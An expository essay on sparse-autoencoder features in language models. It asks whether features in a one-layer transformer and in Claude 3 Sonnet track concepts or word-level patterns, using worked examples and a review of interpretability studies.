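# Do interpretable features in language models reflect conceptual understanding or word-level prediction?

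## What is a feature, and what would make one shallow or deep?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its internal activity consists of many unlabelled numbers. Since 2023, researchers have had a workable way to split that activity into parts called features, many of which people can name. One feature is active on Arabic script, another on the Golden Gate Bridge, and another on mistakes in computer code. It is less clear how much these names reveal about the model. A feature labelled "errors in code" might respond to the code being wrong, or it might respond to a few words that tend to appear near wrong code.

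In 2023 a team at the AI company Anthropic extracted features from a one-layer transformer, a very simple language model. Eight months later it did the same with Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized commercial model. The paper on Sonnet, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), says the small model's features reflected "a very shallow knowledge of the world". A typical one predicted biology nouns after the word "the" in a biology text. Because Sonnet was far larger, the team expected some of its features to show "depth and clarity of understanding". It looked for these in computer code, where people can state exactly whether something is correct.

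The contrast conflates responding to a narrow range of inputs with being useful only for predicting the next word. A feature can have either property without the other. Both models also learned mainly by predicting the next word, so the training task cannot explain why one set of features would be shallower.

### From tokens to logits

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that came next in the training text.

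Nearly all current language models are transformers. In a transformer, each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers from a lookup table. That vector begins the residual stream, a running total at each token that every layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another's. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on one position at a time, through units called neurons. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the running total into logits.

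What a model can compute depends on how many layers it has. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) worked out the smallest cases. A model with no layers can at best learn how often each token follows each other token, such as "Obama" after "Barack". One attention layer, without an MLP, adds only rules of the form "if A came somewhere earlier and the current token is B, raise the odds of C". The one-layer model that Anthropic studied in 2023 also had an MLP layer, which can combine more pieces of context, but its features could still only affect the logits directly, because there were no later layers to use them. This is a reason to expect shallow features in that model, whatever text it was trained on.

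### Why neurons are hard to read

Individual neurons, the most obvious parts of a model to try to name, usually don't have a single clear meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network can represent more things than it has neurons by giving each thing its own direction, a particular mix of activity across many neurons. A space with 500 dimensions has room for only 500 directions at exact right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. Because those directions overlap slightly, when one feature is active, others look slightly active too. This interference is a small problem when features are rare, because rare features, such as those for Korean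 text and HTTP requests, are seldom active in the same sentence.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in small networks trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest, but when they were rarely active, it stored all five at angles to one another. A step that sets small or negative values to zero then filtered out much of the interference. The data were synthetic, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far the results carry over to real networks.

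### The sparse autoencoder and its loss

If features are directions, somebody has to find them. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations out of a few active features from a large set. The set is its dictionary. An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation x, the vector at one layer and one token, and computes a strength for each feature:

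fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the pattern that feature i looks for, bᵢ is an offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then adds up the features' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant vector b, to get a rebuilt activation:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Training minimises a loss with two terms, averaged over many tokens:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases the loss for every active feature, and λ sets its weight. The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because otherwise the SAE could lower it without using fewer features, by shrinking all the strengths and lengthening all the directions to match. Some newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features on each token.

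In a simple example with invented numbers, an activation has only two dimensions and the dictionary has three features, with directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for the word "alone", (−0.5, 0.87) for a wish to be alone, and (−0.5, −0.87) for sadness. The encoder uses the same three vectors with no offsets, and λ is 0.1.

Suppose the phrase "alone in a corridor" produces the activation (2, 0). The encoder's three products are 2, −1 and −1, and ReLU turns these into strengths of 2, 0 and 0. The decoder rebuilds (2, 0) exactly, so the loss is just the penalty, 0.2. Strengths of 3, 1 and 1 would also rebuild (2, 0) exactly, but they would indicate that all three things are present. Only the penalty rules them out, by raising the loss to 0.5.

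Now suppose "I want to be alone" contains the word at strength 2 and the wish at strength 1. The activation is their sum, (1.5, 0.87). The encoder's products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so it misses the wish and gives the word a strength of 1.5 instead of 2. The loss is about 0.9, compared with 0.3 for the correct strengths.

Three features are unusually crowded in two dimensions. Real residual streams have hundreds to tens of thousands of dimensions, and features there interfere with each other much less. But the toy example correctly shows what the loss rewards, which is accuracy and sparsity. No term in the loss rewards a feature for being meaningful, abstract, or useful to the model.

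Bricken and colleagues mostly worked with a dictionary of 4,096 features learned from 512 neurons. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to about 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. Their SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in Sonnet's activations, leaving up to 35% that the features did not capture.

It is also an open question whether a feature is part of the model or a convenient description of it. Bricken and colleagues did not take a side. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) takes the deflationary view that an SAE is a set of linear probes (simple detectors) that nobody has labelled yet. Nothing below depends on the answer, but the uncertainty is a reason not to assume that a model lacks a concept because the dictionary has no feature for it.

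### Labels, ablation and steering

A trained dictionary comes without names. To supply them at scale, researchers show one language model the passages where a feature is most active and ask for a short label. They then give the label alone to another model and measure how well it can predict where the feature is active. The result is an auto-interpretability score, and it comes in several versions:

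- Simulation scoring has the second model guess the feature's strength on every token and correlates the guesses with the truth.
- Detection scoring has it pick out which passages activate the feature.
- Fuzzing marks certain tokens in a passage and has it judge whether they are the right ones.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found that detection and fuzzing are at least five times cheaper than simulation, and that fuzzing agreed best with human ratings (a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection). Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, later rescored the same features while varying incidental choices, and fuzzing scores shifted even when only the phrasing of the label changed. Under simulation and detection, the ten best features on one random draw of example passages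 overlapped with the ten best on another draw about as much as expected by chance. Averages over many features were much more stable, so these scores are safer for describing a dictionary than for judging a single feature.

Even a perfectly stable score would not measure depth, because the easiest feature to label is one that is active on a single word.

The other two tools intervene on the model. Ablation sets a feature's activation to zero while the model runs, which subtracts fᵢdᵢ from the model's activation. The output is then compared with the output of an unmodified run. Almost any subtraction changes the output, so the comparison needs a control. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) picked features whose directions pointed at a coherent cluster of tokens, such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". They paired each with a control feature from the same layer,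 matched in size and active at the same position. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model, ablating the chosen feature moved the logit of its top token further than ablating the control did. The median shift was between 0.8 and 7.1 for the chosen features, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls.

Steering sets a feature's activation to a chosen value, often several times the highest value it reaches on ordinary text. The results can be vivid and show what the feature is able to do. But they are somewhat weaker evidence than ablation of what the feature does on a given text, because the model may never reach such a state by itself.

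### A scale from word to concept

The shallowest kind is the single-token feature. Bricken and colleagues found some that were active on the token " P", the first piece of words like "Pattern", apparently on every occurrence and whatever the text was about. A token-in-context feature is deeper because it is active on one token only in one kind of text. The standard example is active on "the" in mathematical writing and raises the odds of "denominator" or "theorem". The deepest kind is the abstract feature, which is active on a meaning or situation that people can express in many different words. For example, Sonnet's code-error feature is active on a misspelt variable name, a division by zero and a function call with text where a number should be, and these need not share any tokens.

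A large model has both shallow and deep features. The labels in the toy example above come from Sonnet's real dictionary. On a prompt in which John says "I want to be alone right now", Templeton and colleagues found two features active at once, one for the word "alone" and one for the need to be alone. The second is also active on phrases like "she would probably want some time to herself", where the first would not be.

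Some features are broad without being abstract, which complicates the scale from shallow to deep. A feature for DNA sequences or Arabic script is active on many different tokens, yet a short list of permitted characters nearly defines it. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) provides the only easily computed numerical measure available, the entropy of a feature's activation over tokens. The entropy is zero bits if all the activation falls on one token and two bits if it spreads evenly over four. Low entropy is good evidence that a feature is shallow, but a DNA feature or pure noise would also have high entropy, so high entropy is poor evidence that a feature is deep. The paper does not present entropy as a direct measure of abstractness.

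A feature's place on the scale also depends partly on the size of the dictionary, so some of a model's apparent shallowness comes from using a dictionary that is too coarse. When Bricken and colleagues trained larger dictionaries on the same model, the " P" feature split into many features for " P" in different contexts.

### What switches a feature on, and what it does

The scale describes what activates a feature, but not what the feature does once active. The encoder and decoder are different sets of weights, and in Liu and Deng's terms, the encoder reads from the residual stream and the decoder writes to it. Either can be interpretable when the other is not.

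The mathematical "the" feature looks like a feature for a word if we judge it by its strongest activations. But it is also active on "special" and "this" in mathematical text, and a noun phrase tends to follow all three words. Described by its effect, it is a feature for predicting a mathematical noun phrase, which is a little less shallow than its label suggests.

In larger models, the words that activate a feature can differ completely from the words it promotes. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, studied features in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. One feature was active on the word "primary". Moderate steering with it did not change the theme of the text, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from the word "primary". Another feature promoted the word "hair", and moderate steering with it produced a fluent sentence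 about a girl whose hair was a mess. Arad and colleagues call the first kind an input feature and the second an output feature, and they rarely found a feature that scored high as both. But their input score counts only activating tokens that the feature also promotes, so a feature that detects one thing and promotes another scores zero, even if its trigger is clear.

A feature may also have no direct tie to any input or output token. Liu and Deng point out that it can change the attention pattern in the next layer, by altering which positions a given position attends to or how strongly later positions attend to it. An abstract feature in the middle of a model could easily work this way, and then the input words that most activate it and the output words it most promotes would reveal little about what it does.

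### Five tests

We cannot, then, use labels and scores to tell whether a feature represents a concept or the words around it. Five questions can help us begin to tell them apart. Whether a feature that passed all five would amount to understanding is a separate, partly philosophical question.

1. Is a cue alone enough to activate the feature? A cue is a word, phrase or style that often accompanies a concept. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested for this in features that other methods would label as "reasoning". Models that reason in writing say "wait" a lot, so a feature for the word "wait" separates reasoning from other text very well and has nothing to do with reasoning. Their remedy is to find the tokens on which a feature is most active, insert about three of them into text that contains no reasoning, and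 see whether the feature comes on. They count a feature as token-driven if the insertion raises its average activation by at least 0.8 standard deviations. A feature that fails has not necessarily missed the concept, since cue and concept usually occur together, but its activity can no longer count as evidence for the concept.

2. Does the feature survive a change of wording, language or medium? If it follows a meaning, a paraphrase or translation should still activate it, and so perhaps should a picture. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, automated a mild version. They had a language model write ten new texts in the likeness of a feature's activating examples and counted how many activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with auto-interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 responded to half of the new texts or fewer. That is only 6%, but the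 filtering beforehand had removed nearly four fifths of the sampled features, and new texts in the likeness of the old ones are an easier test than a real change of wording. Failures need care here as well. Bricken and colleagues' main Arabic feature skipped the prefix "al-", and exactly there a second Arabic feature took over.

3. Does the feature respond to facts that the text leaves unstated? Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet a prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. A California feature was active, though the prompt never mentions California. No cue in the ordinary sense can explain that. Plain association still might, because Bryant's name and California's turn up together in a great many documents, so the convincing cases are ones where the inferred fact is new or where association points the wrong way.

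4. Does the model use the feature? An SAE could pick up a pattern that is present in the activations and that no later layer touches. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) puts the requirement plainly: a causal claim needs an intervention on the feature and a measurement of what changes. An SAE of the standard kind trains only on activations and never on their consequences, so it is real evidence when ablating a feature has the effect that its label predicts. Steering needs more suspicion. As Ma and colleagues note, pushing up a "wait" feature may just make the model write "wait" more often, and the output will look more thoughtful for it.

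5. Is the feature absent from an untrained model? Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer model, which destroys whatever it had learned, and trained a dictionary on the wreck. Many single-token features appeared anyway, for "span", "file" and the full stop among others. Tokens that differ on the way in still differ after random weights have scrambled them, and an SAE can find that difference without the model having learned anything. The remaining features in the shuffled model fired on odd subsets of code or LaTeX, and Bricken and colleagues could not find sensible labels for them. A random baseline of this kind helps to separate what a model learned from what was already in the text, as far as a feature's activity goes. For a feature's effects the fourth test does that job: Bricken and colleagues argue that, because the SAE never sees those effects, any sense they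 make must come from the model.

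## What do the features of a one-layer transformer track?

The features of a one-layer transformer mostly track what kind of text the model is reading and which token it has just read, and they raise the probability of the tokens that tend to come next. Templeton and colleagues called this shallow, and Bricken and colleagues' paper largely supports that description. But a few features have surprisingly subtle triggers.

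### The model and its dictionaries

Bricken and colleagues trained a transformer with one attention layer, one MLP layer of 512 neurons and a residual stream of 128 dimensions. The training data was 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of web text, books, code, chat logs and scientific papers. They then recorded the MLP neurons' activity at about 8 billion tokens and trained SAEs on the recordings, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 features.

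Most of the detailed analysis used a dictionary of 4,096 features. In a sample of 100 million tokens, 168 of them never activated. Another 292 activated less than once per million tokens and looked like by-products of the SAE's training, which left 3,636 to interpret. One author scored a sample of features and neurons, without knowing which were which, on how clear and consistent an explanation each allowed. Out of a possible 14, the median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons.

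To test how much of the MLP layer the dictionary captured, the team measured the model's loss, its average prediction error. Deleting the layer's output increases the loss. Replacing the neurons' activity with the SAE's reconstruction increases it only 21% as much, so the 4,096 features recover 79% of the layer's contribution to prediction. The largest dictionary recovers 94.5%.

Bricken and colleagues think these percentages are too generous because the comparison is with a model that has a whole layer deleted, which is easy to beat. They found that training a transformer from scratch with a small MLP layer gave similarly high figures. They also expect a long tail of rare features, each accounting for very little of the loss.

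The features seem to be reproducible. A typical feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match among the features of a second transformer, which was trained on the same text from a different random start. For neurons, the correlation was 0.46. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher whose comment appears with the paper, found interpretable features in another one-layer model, including one for words in title case and one for the phrase "and I".

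### Contexts, words in context and set phrases

Four features were studied in the most detail because a simple program can check what they respond to: Arabic script, Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64, which is a way of writing arbitrary data, such as an image, as ordinary characters. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active.

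The DNA feature is active on long runs of A, C, G and T. It is also active on the characters that conventionally introduce a sequence, such as the 5'- in 5'-TCT, before any DNA has appeared. So it tracks whether DNA is likely to come next, which is slightly different from whether the current text is DNA.

Features like these, which respond to a whole context, were common, but the number of token-in-context features surprised the team more. One such feature is active on the opening angle bracket in HTML. In one of the larger dictionaries, over a hundred features respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different kind of text.

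Other features respond to a particular sequence of tokens. One predicts the 19 in COVID-19. The attention layer alone could have made this prediction, but the model also uses the MLP layer. In the larger dictionaries, a series of very specific features together reproduces part of the phrase "MERCHANTABILITY or FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE", which appears at the top of many open-source code files. The model has memorised this string and can complete it without representing anything about warranties. Bricken and colleagues found it somewhat surprising that a layer of 512 neurons had room for such narrow features.

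### Every feature acts on the next token

In this model the MLP layer is the last step before the output, so a feature's effect on the logits takes only two matrix multiplications to work out:

change in logits = fᵢ × (dᵢ W_out W_U)

Here fᵢ is the feature's strength and dᵢ its direction, as before. W_out holds the weights that carry the MLP layer's activity into the residual stream, and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The part in brackets is a fixed list with one number for each token in the vocabulary, so doubling the feature's strength doubles its effect on every logit. The formula is approximate because it leaves out a rescaling step just before the output.

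In this model, features usually promote tokens that fit the text that activates them. The Arabic feature mostly promotes pieces of Arabic characters, and ablating it makes the model worse at predicting Arabic text. Given only a feature's label, a language model correctly predicted whether the feature would promote a given token 74% of the time, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing.

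However, the list of tokens a feature promotes is very noisy. One feature is active on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citation codes, and promotes the full stop that comes next. A feature in the second transformer is active in almost exactly the same places, with a correlation of 0.98, but the two features' logit effects are negatively correlated. Both features promote the full stop, but their effects differ on tokens that would never appear there anyway.

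The likely cause is superposition again, this time among the weights. Features affect the logits through a residual stream with far fewer dimensions than there are tokens in the vocabulary, so a feature can't raise one token's logit without changing others. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) reproduced the pattern in small synthetic networks in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. When they trained two networks from different random starts, the useful weights were clearly positive in both, while the unwanted weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. They also note that the base64 feature's useful and unwanted weights overlap in size, so ignoring the small ones does not solve the problem.

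*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) found the same thing in a new one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. It used a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to predict the MLP layer's output from its input. One feature is active on the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights point to Arabic-script tokens. Those tokens moved down the list when the weights were ranked by how much they change the model's predictions on real text. For a feature active on Chinese text, the largest weights made sense even before this re-ranking, and promoted the first bytes of Chinese characters. A feature's top tokens are therefore usually informative, but an odd one among them may mean nothing.

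Even a feature that activated on every sarcastic sentence, regardless of wording, could only promote one fixed list of next tokens in this model. So we can judge how much the model learned from its training text only by looking at what activates its features.

### Feature splitting

Like the " P" feature, the base64 feature divides in larger dictionaries. A single feature covers all base64 text in the 512-feature dictionary, but there are three base64 features in the dictionary of 4,096 and many more in the dictionary of 16,384. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. The nouns that different "the" features promote show how fine the distinctions become. The feature for mathematics in general is from the 512-feature dictionary, and the other three are from the 16,384-feature dictionary.

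| Kind of text | Words promoted after "the" |
|---|---|
| Mathematics in general | denominator, remainder, theorem |
| Machine learning | dataset, classifier |
| Abstract algebra and topology | quotient, subgroup |
| Gravitation and field theory | gauge, Lagrangian, spacetime |

The splitting does not form a strict tree, because some features in a larger dictionary combine parts of several features from a smaller one. *A is for Absorption* (2024) introduced a way to measure splitting on a simpler task, detecting a word's first letter. As *Tree SAE* (2026) describes it, the method first finds the feature that best detects, say, words beginning with P. The P feature counts as split if adding further features raises the detection score by more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

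Bricken and colleagues conjecture that the model has an ideal set of features that form clusters. Features in a cluster point in similar directions because they have similar effects. For example, a feature active on full stops in novels and one active on full stops in news reports would both promote a space and a capital letter. A small dictionary has to represent each cluster with one feature that blends the cluster's members, while a larger dictionary can separate them.

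This would explain why small dictionaries contain so many single-token features. The model has no reason to spend neurons on them, because the direct path from input to output can already learn what usually follows a given token. A coarse SAE may simply be merging features for the same token in many separate contexts. (Some single-token features would turn up regardless, as the model with shuffled weights showed.)

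The conjecture may also be wrong that there is a definite set of features to find. Bricken and colleagues raise the possibility that some of what the model represents varies continuously, along a curve or surface in activation space. An SAE would have to divide that curve or surface into pieces, and a larger dictionary would always produce smaller pieces. Either way, larger dictionaries for this model mostly add features for more specific combinations of word and topic, and very few that are more abstract than those in the small dictionaries.

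### Why would "the" in physics need its own feature?

A model could have one feature for each word and one for each subject, and switch on two at a time. Researchers call this a compositional code. In a local code, each combination has its own feature, such as "the" in physics or "the" in algebra. This seems wasteful, since 100 words and 100 subjects would require 10,000 features instead of 200.

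A local code has an advantage when the next step can only add up its inputs, as is the case here. In an invented example, the token "Lagrangian" starts with a logit of 0, and the exponentials of all the other tokens' logits add up to 1,000. Its probability is then 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. If the right probability after "the" in a physics text is about 5%, the token needs a logit of about 4.

With a compositional code, the "the" feature and the physics feature must together add those 4 points, say 2 each. But each feature adds its 2 points whenever it is active, even when the other isn't. A joint feature can add all 4 points only when "the" appears in physics text.

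| Text so far | Separate features, +2 each | One joint feature, +4 |
|---|---|---|
| A recipe, not after "the" | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| A recipe, after "the" | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Physics, not after "the" | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Physics, after "the" | 5.2% | 5.2% |

With separate features, "Lagrangian" becomes seven times too likely after "the" in a recipe, which makes words like "oven" less likely than they should be. Dividing the points differently only causes errors elsewhere. If the physics feature supplied all 4 points, predictions in recipes would be accurate, but "Lagrangian" would have a 5% chance after every word in a physics text. However the points are divided, separate features mean that a physics context adds the same amount to the logit for "Lagrangian" after "the" as after any other word.

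The MLP layer is well suited to building the joint feature. Attention can use earlier words to bring in evidence that the text is about physics, and the residual stream already holds the current token. If t is 1 for "the" and 0 otherwise, and p is 1 for physics and 0 otherwise, then ReLU(t + p − 1) is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. In the real model, many neurons compute the feature together, but the principle is the same.

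Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, gives a more general version with coloured shapes. Suppose a later step should pick out black circles and white triangles, but not black triangles or white circles. A weighted sum can do this if the code has a unit for each combination of colour and shape, but not if it has only one unit for each colour and one for each shape. In that case, the two wanted objects together have the same four properties as the two unwanted ones, so the two pairs have equal total scores and the wanted objects cannot both score higher than the unwanted ones.

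Olah describes a code with a unit for every combination of colour and shape. A simple detector for "red" would work perfectly on this code by adding up the units for red circles, red squares and red triangles, but it would be misleading to conclude that the code has a feature for red. Similarly, being able to read "this is physics" from a model's activity does not show that the model represents physics as a single feature.

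The local code may come from the SAE rather than from the one-layer model itself. A joint feature describes "the" in physics text with one active feature, whereas separate features for the word and the subject would need two. The SAE's sparsity penalty therefore favours joint features even if the model keeps word and subject apart. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge this but think the model does use local codes to some extent, because they allow sharper predictions.

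I find their argument plausible rather than decisive.

The nouns in the table of "the" features don't settle the question, since separate features for "the" and for field theory would also raise the logit for "Lagrangian" when both were active. A more telling test would measure whether a field theory context raises that logit by more after "the" than after other words. The argument is also strongest for a one-layer model. In a deeper model, an early layer could represent "the" and physics separately and a later layer could combine them, so only the last layer would have the same pressure to represent them together.

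### Loops through the text

The model has no second attention layer, so a feature active at one token cannot directly affect how the model processes later tokens. During text generation, it can affect them indirectly by making certain tokens more likely. When the model outputs one of those tokens, it becomes part of the input at the next step.

In the simplest loop, a feature promotes tokens that activate it again. For example, the base64 feature promotes tokens typical of base64, such as "Qg" and "zA", so it activates again when the model outputs one of them. Other loops involve two features, each promoting tokens that activate the other. In names like ARRAY_MAX_VALUE, which programmers often write, one feature is active on the capitalised words and another on the underscores.

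Many loops of this kind exist only because of how the tokeniser splits text. It usually splits a Tamil character into two tokens, one for the rough alphabetic block and one for the exact character, so one feature handles the first token and another handles the second. In Chinese, common characters have their own tokens and rarer ones are split in two, so one feature is active after any complete character and the other is active partway through a split one.

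Bricken and colleagues compare these systems to finite state automata, simple machines that step between a fixed set of states. Four features are enough to produce plausible HTML, with a tag, a line break, some indentation and another tag. Another group produces lines like those in an internet chat room, with a username in angle brackets and a remark about Linux. All these examples come from the 512-feature dictionary. In larger dictionaries, each loop becomes a more complicated system.

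During training, the model always continued real text, and it never learned these features as a group. They fit together because real HTML and real chat logs have regular patterns. In these loops, the model needs only a few features to produce well-formed HTML, each of which responds to the text so far and makes the next piece more likely. A well-formed page therefore does not by itself show that a model keeps a plan of the page.

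### How shallow are the triggers?

The best argument against calling these features "shallow" comes from one of the three base64 features in the 4,096-feature dictionary. Two of the three are easy to explain: one is mainly active on letters and the other on single digits. The digit feature boosts further digits much less, because the tokeniser would have joined two neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token indicates that the next token won't start with a digit.

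The third feature seemed at first to follow no rule. One clue was its strong response to the token "ICAgICAg", which is six spaces encoded in base64. The team decoded the feature's strongest examples and found text in ASCII, the standard code for English letters, digits and punctuation. The strongest examples for the other two features did not contain such text. So a model with one layer and 512 neurons distinguishes base64-encoded ASCII text from other base64, a distinction few people could make by eye and nobody on the team had thought to look for.

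The model can produce this behavior without decoding anything, even though the feature seems to respond to a fact that the text doesn't state. Base64 turns every three bytes of data into four characters, and every byte of ASCII text begins with a zero bit. As a result, when the data is ASCII text, the first character in each group of four can only be a capital letter or a lowercase letter from a to f. Common pieces of text also produce recurring strings, such as "ICAg" for three spaces. A feature that detected only these patterns would behave as this one does. Its trigger is subtle and is evidence that the model learned more than which words go with which topics, but it is still a pattern in the characters.

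The features reflect less knowledge of the world than of text. The larger dictionaries have features for Australia, Canada, Africa, and Israel and Palestine, which promote the names of places in those regions where the grammar allows. Bricken and colleagues compared their features with neurons that Goh and colleagues had found in models trained on both images and text, some of which detected particular people or emotions. The one-layer model has some features for people, but they only respond to a person's name and promote the words that tend to follow it, or predict the name itself. The team found no features that clearly matched the emotion neurons.

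The narrow person features are the stronger evidence because they show how the model handles a person when it has a feature for one. The missing emotion features are harder to interpret. The dictionary leaves out part of what the layer does, and splitting could have scattered an emotion over many features that nobody would recognise as related. Having only one layer doesn't rule out an emotion feature, since the model has a feature for text about fantasy games and angry writing also has a typical vocabulary. A model this small may lack emotion features because detecting anger would improve its next-word predictions much less than detecting that the text is a physics paper or a chat log.

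## What do features in a large model respond to?

Some features in a large model respond to things that have no fixed wording. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when text names the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Korean or Greek, and when the input is a photograph of the bridge. Another feature is active on several unrelated kinds of programming mistake. A third is active on functions that add two numbers, including one that adds only by calling another function. The paper is still the main evidence that features can respond to more than a particular word in a particular type of text, but its detailed tests cover only a handful of features out of millions.

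### Three dictionaries from the middle layer

The team trained SAEs of three sizes on Sonnet's residual stream, halfway through the model. Many features in the larger SAEs were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Working features |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

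The team chose the middle of the model for three reasons. The residual stream has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer, so training takes less compute. It also adds up the output of all earlier layers, which helps when the model builds a feature gradually over several of them. And the team expected to find abstract features there. The results therefore come from a favourable layer, and other layers might contain fewer such features. Half of the network comes after a feature in the middle, so its effect, unlike that of a feature in the one-layer model, need not be a fixed list of next tokens.

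Even the largest dictionary lacks features for many concepts that Sonnet can use. Sonnet can list every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60% of them. The team checked whether having a feature depends on how often a concept's name appears in text, using between 100 and 200 chemical elements and similar numbers of cities, animals and foods. A dictionary with N working features had about an even chance of having a feature for a concept that appears once in every N tokens. By this rule, finding a feature for something that appears once in a billion tokens would take about a billion working features.

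Features split here as they do in the one-layer model. The smallest dictionary has one feature for San Francisco, the middle one has two and the largest has eleven. Larger dictionaries also add new subjects. The two larger ones have a group of earthquake features near the San Francisco features, and the smallest has nothing similar there.

### The bridge in words and pictures

The strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature are nearly all on references to the bridge. Weaker ones include other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere. To measure this, the team took about 1,000 activations and had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model in the same family, score how well the label fitted the text:

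- 0 if the label was irrelevant to the whole passage
- 1 if it was only vaguely related, or related to a distant part of the passage
- 2 if it was loosely related to the active token, or related to text nearby
- 3 if it cleanly identified the active text

Where the feature was strongly active, Opus judged the text highly consistent with the label. The scores fell as the activation weakened.

The rubric measures specificity, which is how reliably the concept is present when the feature is active. It cannot distinguish a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge from a feature for the phrase "Golden Gate Bridge". All five top examples that Templeton and colleagues print contain that phrase, so a feature for the phrase would have scored just as well.

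The dictionary contains features for the words "Golden Gate Bridge" as well as for the bridge. On the token "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active feature is the one for the bridge. The next four respond to the word "bridge" in several languages, words in phrases containing "Golden Gate", "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu. The bridge feature is interesting only if it does something these word-level features don't.

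To test whether the feature depends on the English phrase, the team took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and removed any English in brackets. In every language, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature. This rules out the English phrase as the trigger. But each sentence contains the bridge's name in its own language, so a feature that responded only to the name in many languages could produce the same result.

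A photograph doesn't have this problem. The team set aside features that were also active on a picture of Taylor Swift, because some features are active on almost any image. Of the remaining features, the bridge feature responded most strongly to a picture of the bridge, followed by two features for places and phone numbers in San Francisco. The SAE had trained only on text and could not have learned which pictures go with which words, so Sonnet itself must represent the picture and the name along a shared direction. Even if the feature only responds to a very complete collection of things that refer to the bridge, there is little difference between such a collection and a concept of the bridge.

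Steering the feature to ten times its maximum activation made Sonnet describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic put a steered version online for 24 hours, and its *Golden Gate Claude* describes some typical answers. Asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longs to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The feature evidently brings in facts about the bridge as well as its name.

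### When the concept is present but the feature is silent

Sensitivity measures how reliably a feature is active when its concept is present. The 2024 paper barely tested this, apart from the Wikipedia sentences, because the team had no unbiased way to collect texts about a concept.

Two months later, Turner, Jermyn and Batson (2024) tested how often features are active when their concept is present, in *Measuring Feature Sensitivity Using Dataset Filtering*, a note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. For each of four features from the Sonnet paper, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 passages of 128 tokens from 0 to 10 for relevance to the feature's label. They then checked whether the feature was active anywhere in the passages with high ratings. The Golden Gate Bridge came up too rarely to test. The other three features, for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and tourist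 attractions, were inactive in most of the passages where their concept was present.

For example, the brain sciences feature did not activate at any point in a passage about proteins that stop nerve fibres from growing through scar tissue, although the passage was rated 10 for relevance. The tourist attractions feature did not activate on a passage about Angkor Wat. The label "brain sciences" is probably too broad. The top examples in the Sonnet paper are mostly from people discussing books about neuroscience or asking whether to study the subject, and there is no reason to expect a feature for that kind of conversation to activate on cell biology.

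Other features respond to some of the instances that the original feature misses. Turner, Jermyn and Batson found one that is often active close to the word "brain" where the original feature is inactive. Several features may represent neuroscience together, just as several features in the one-layer model each covered part of Arabic script. But Turner and colleagues could not account for every clear instance of a concept this way, and they warn that the dictionaries may not capture everything Sonnet represents about these topics.

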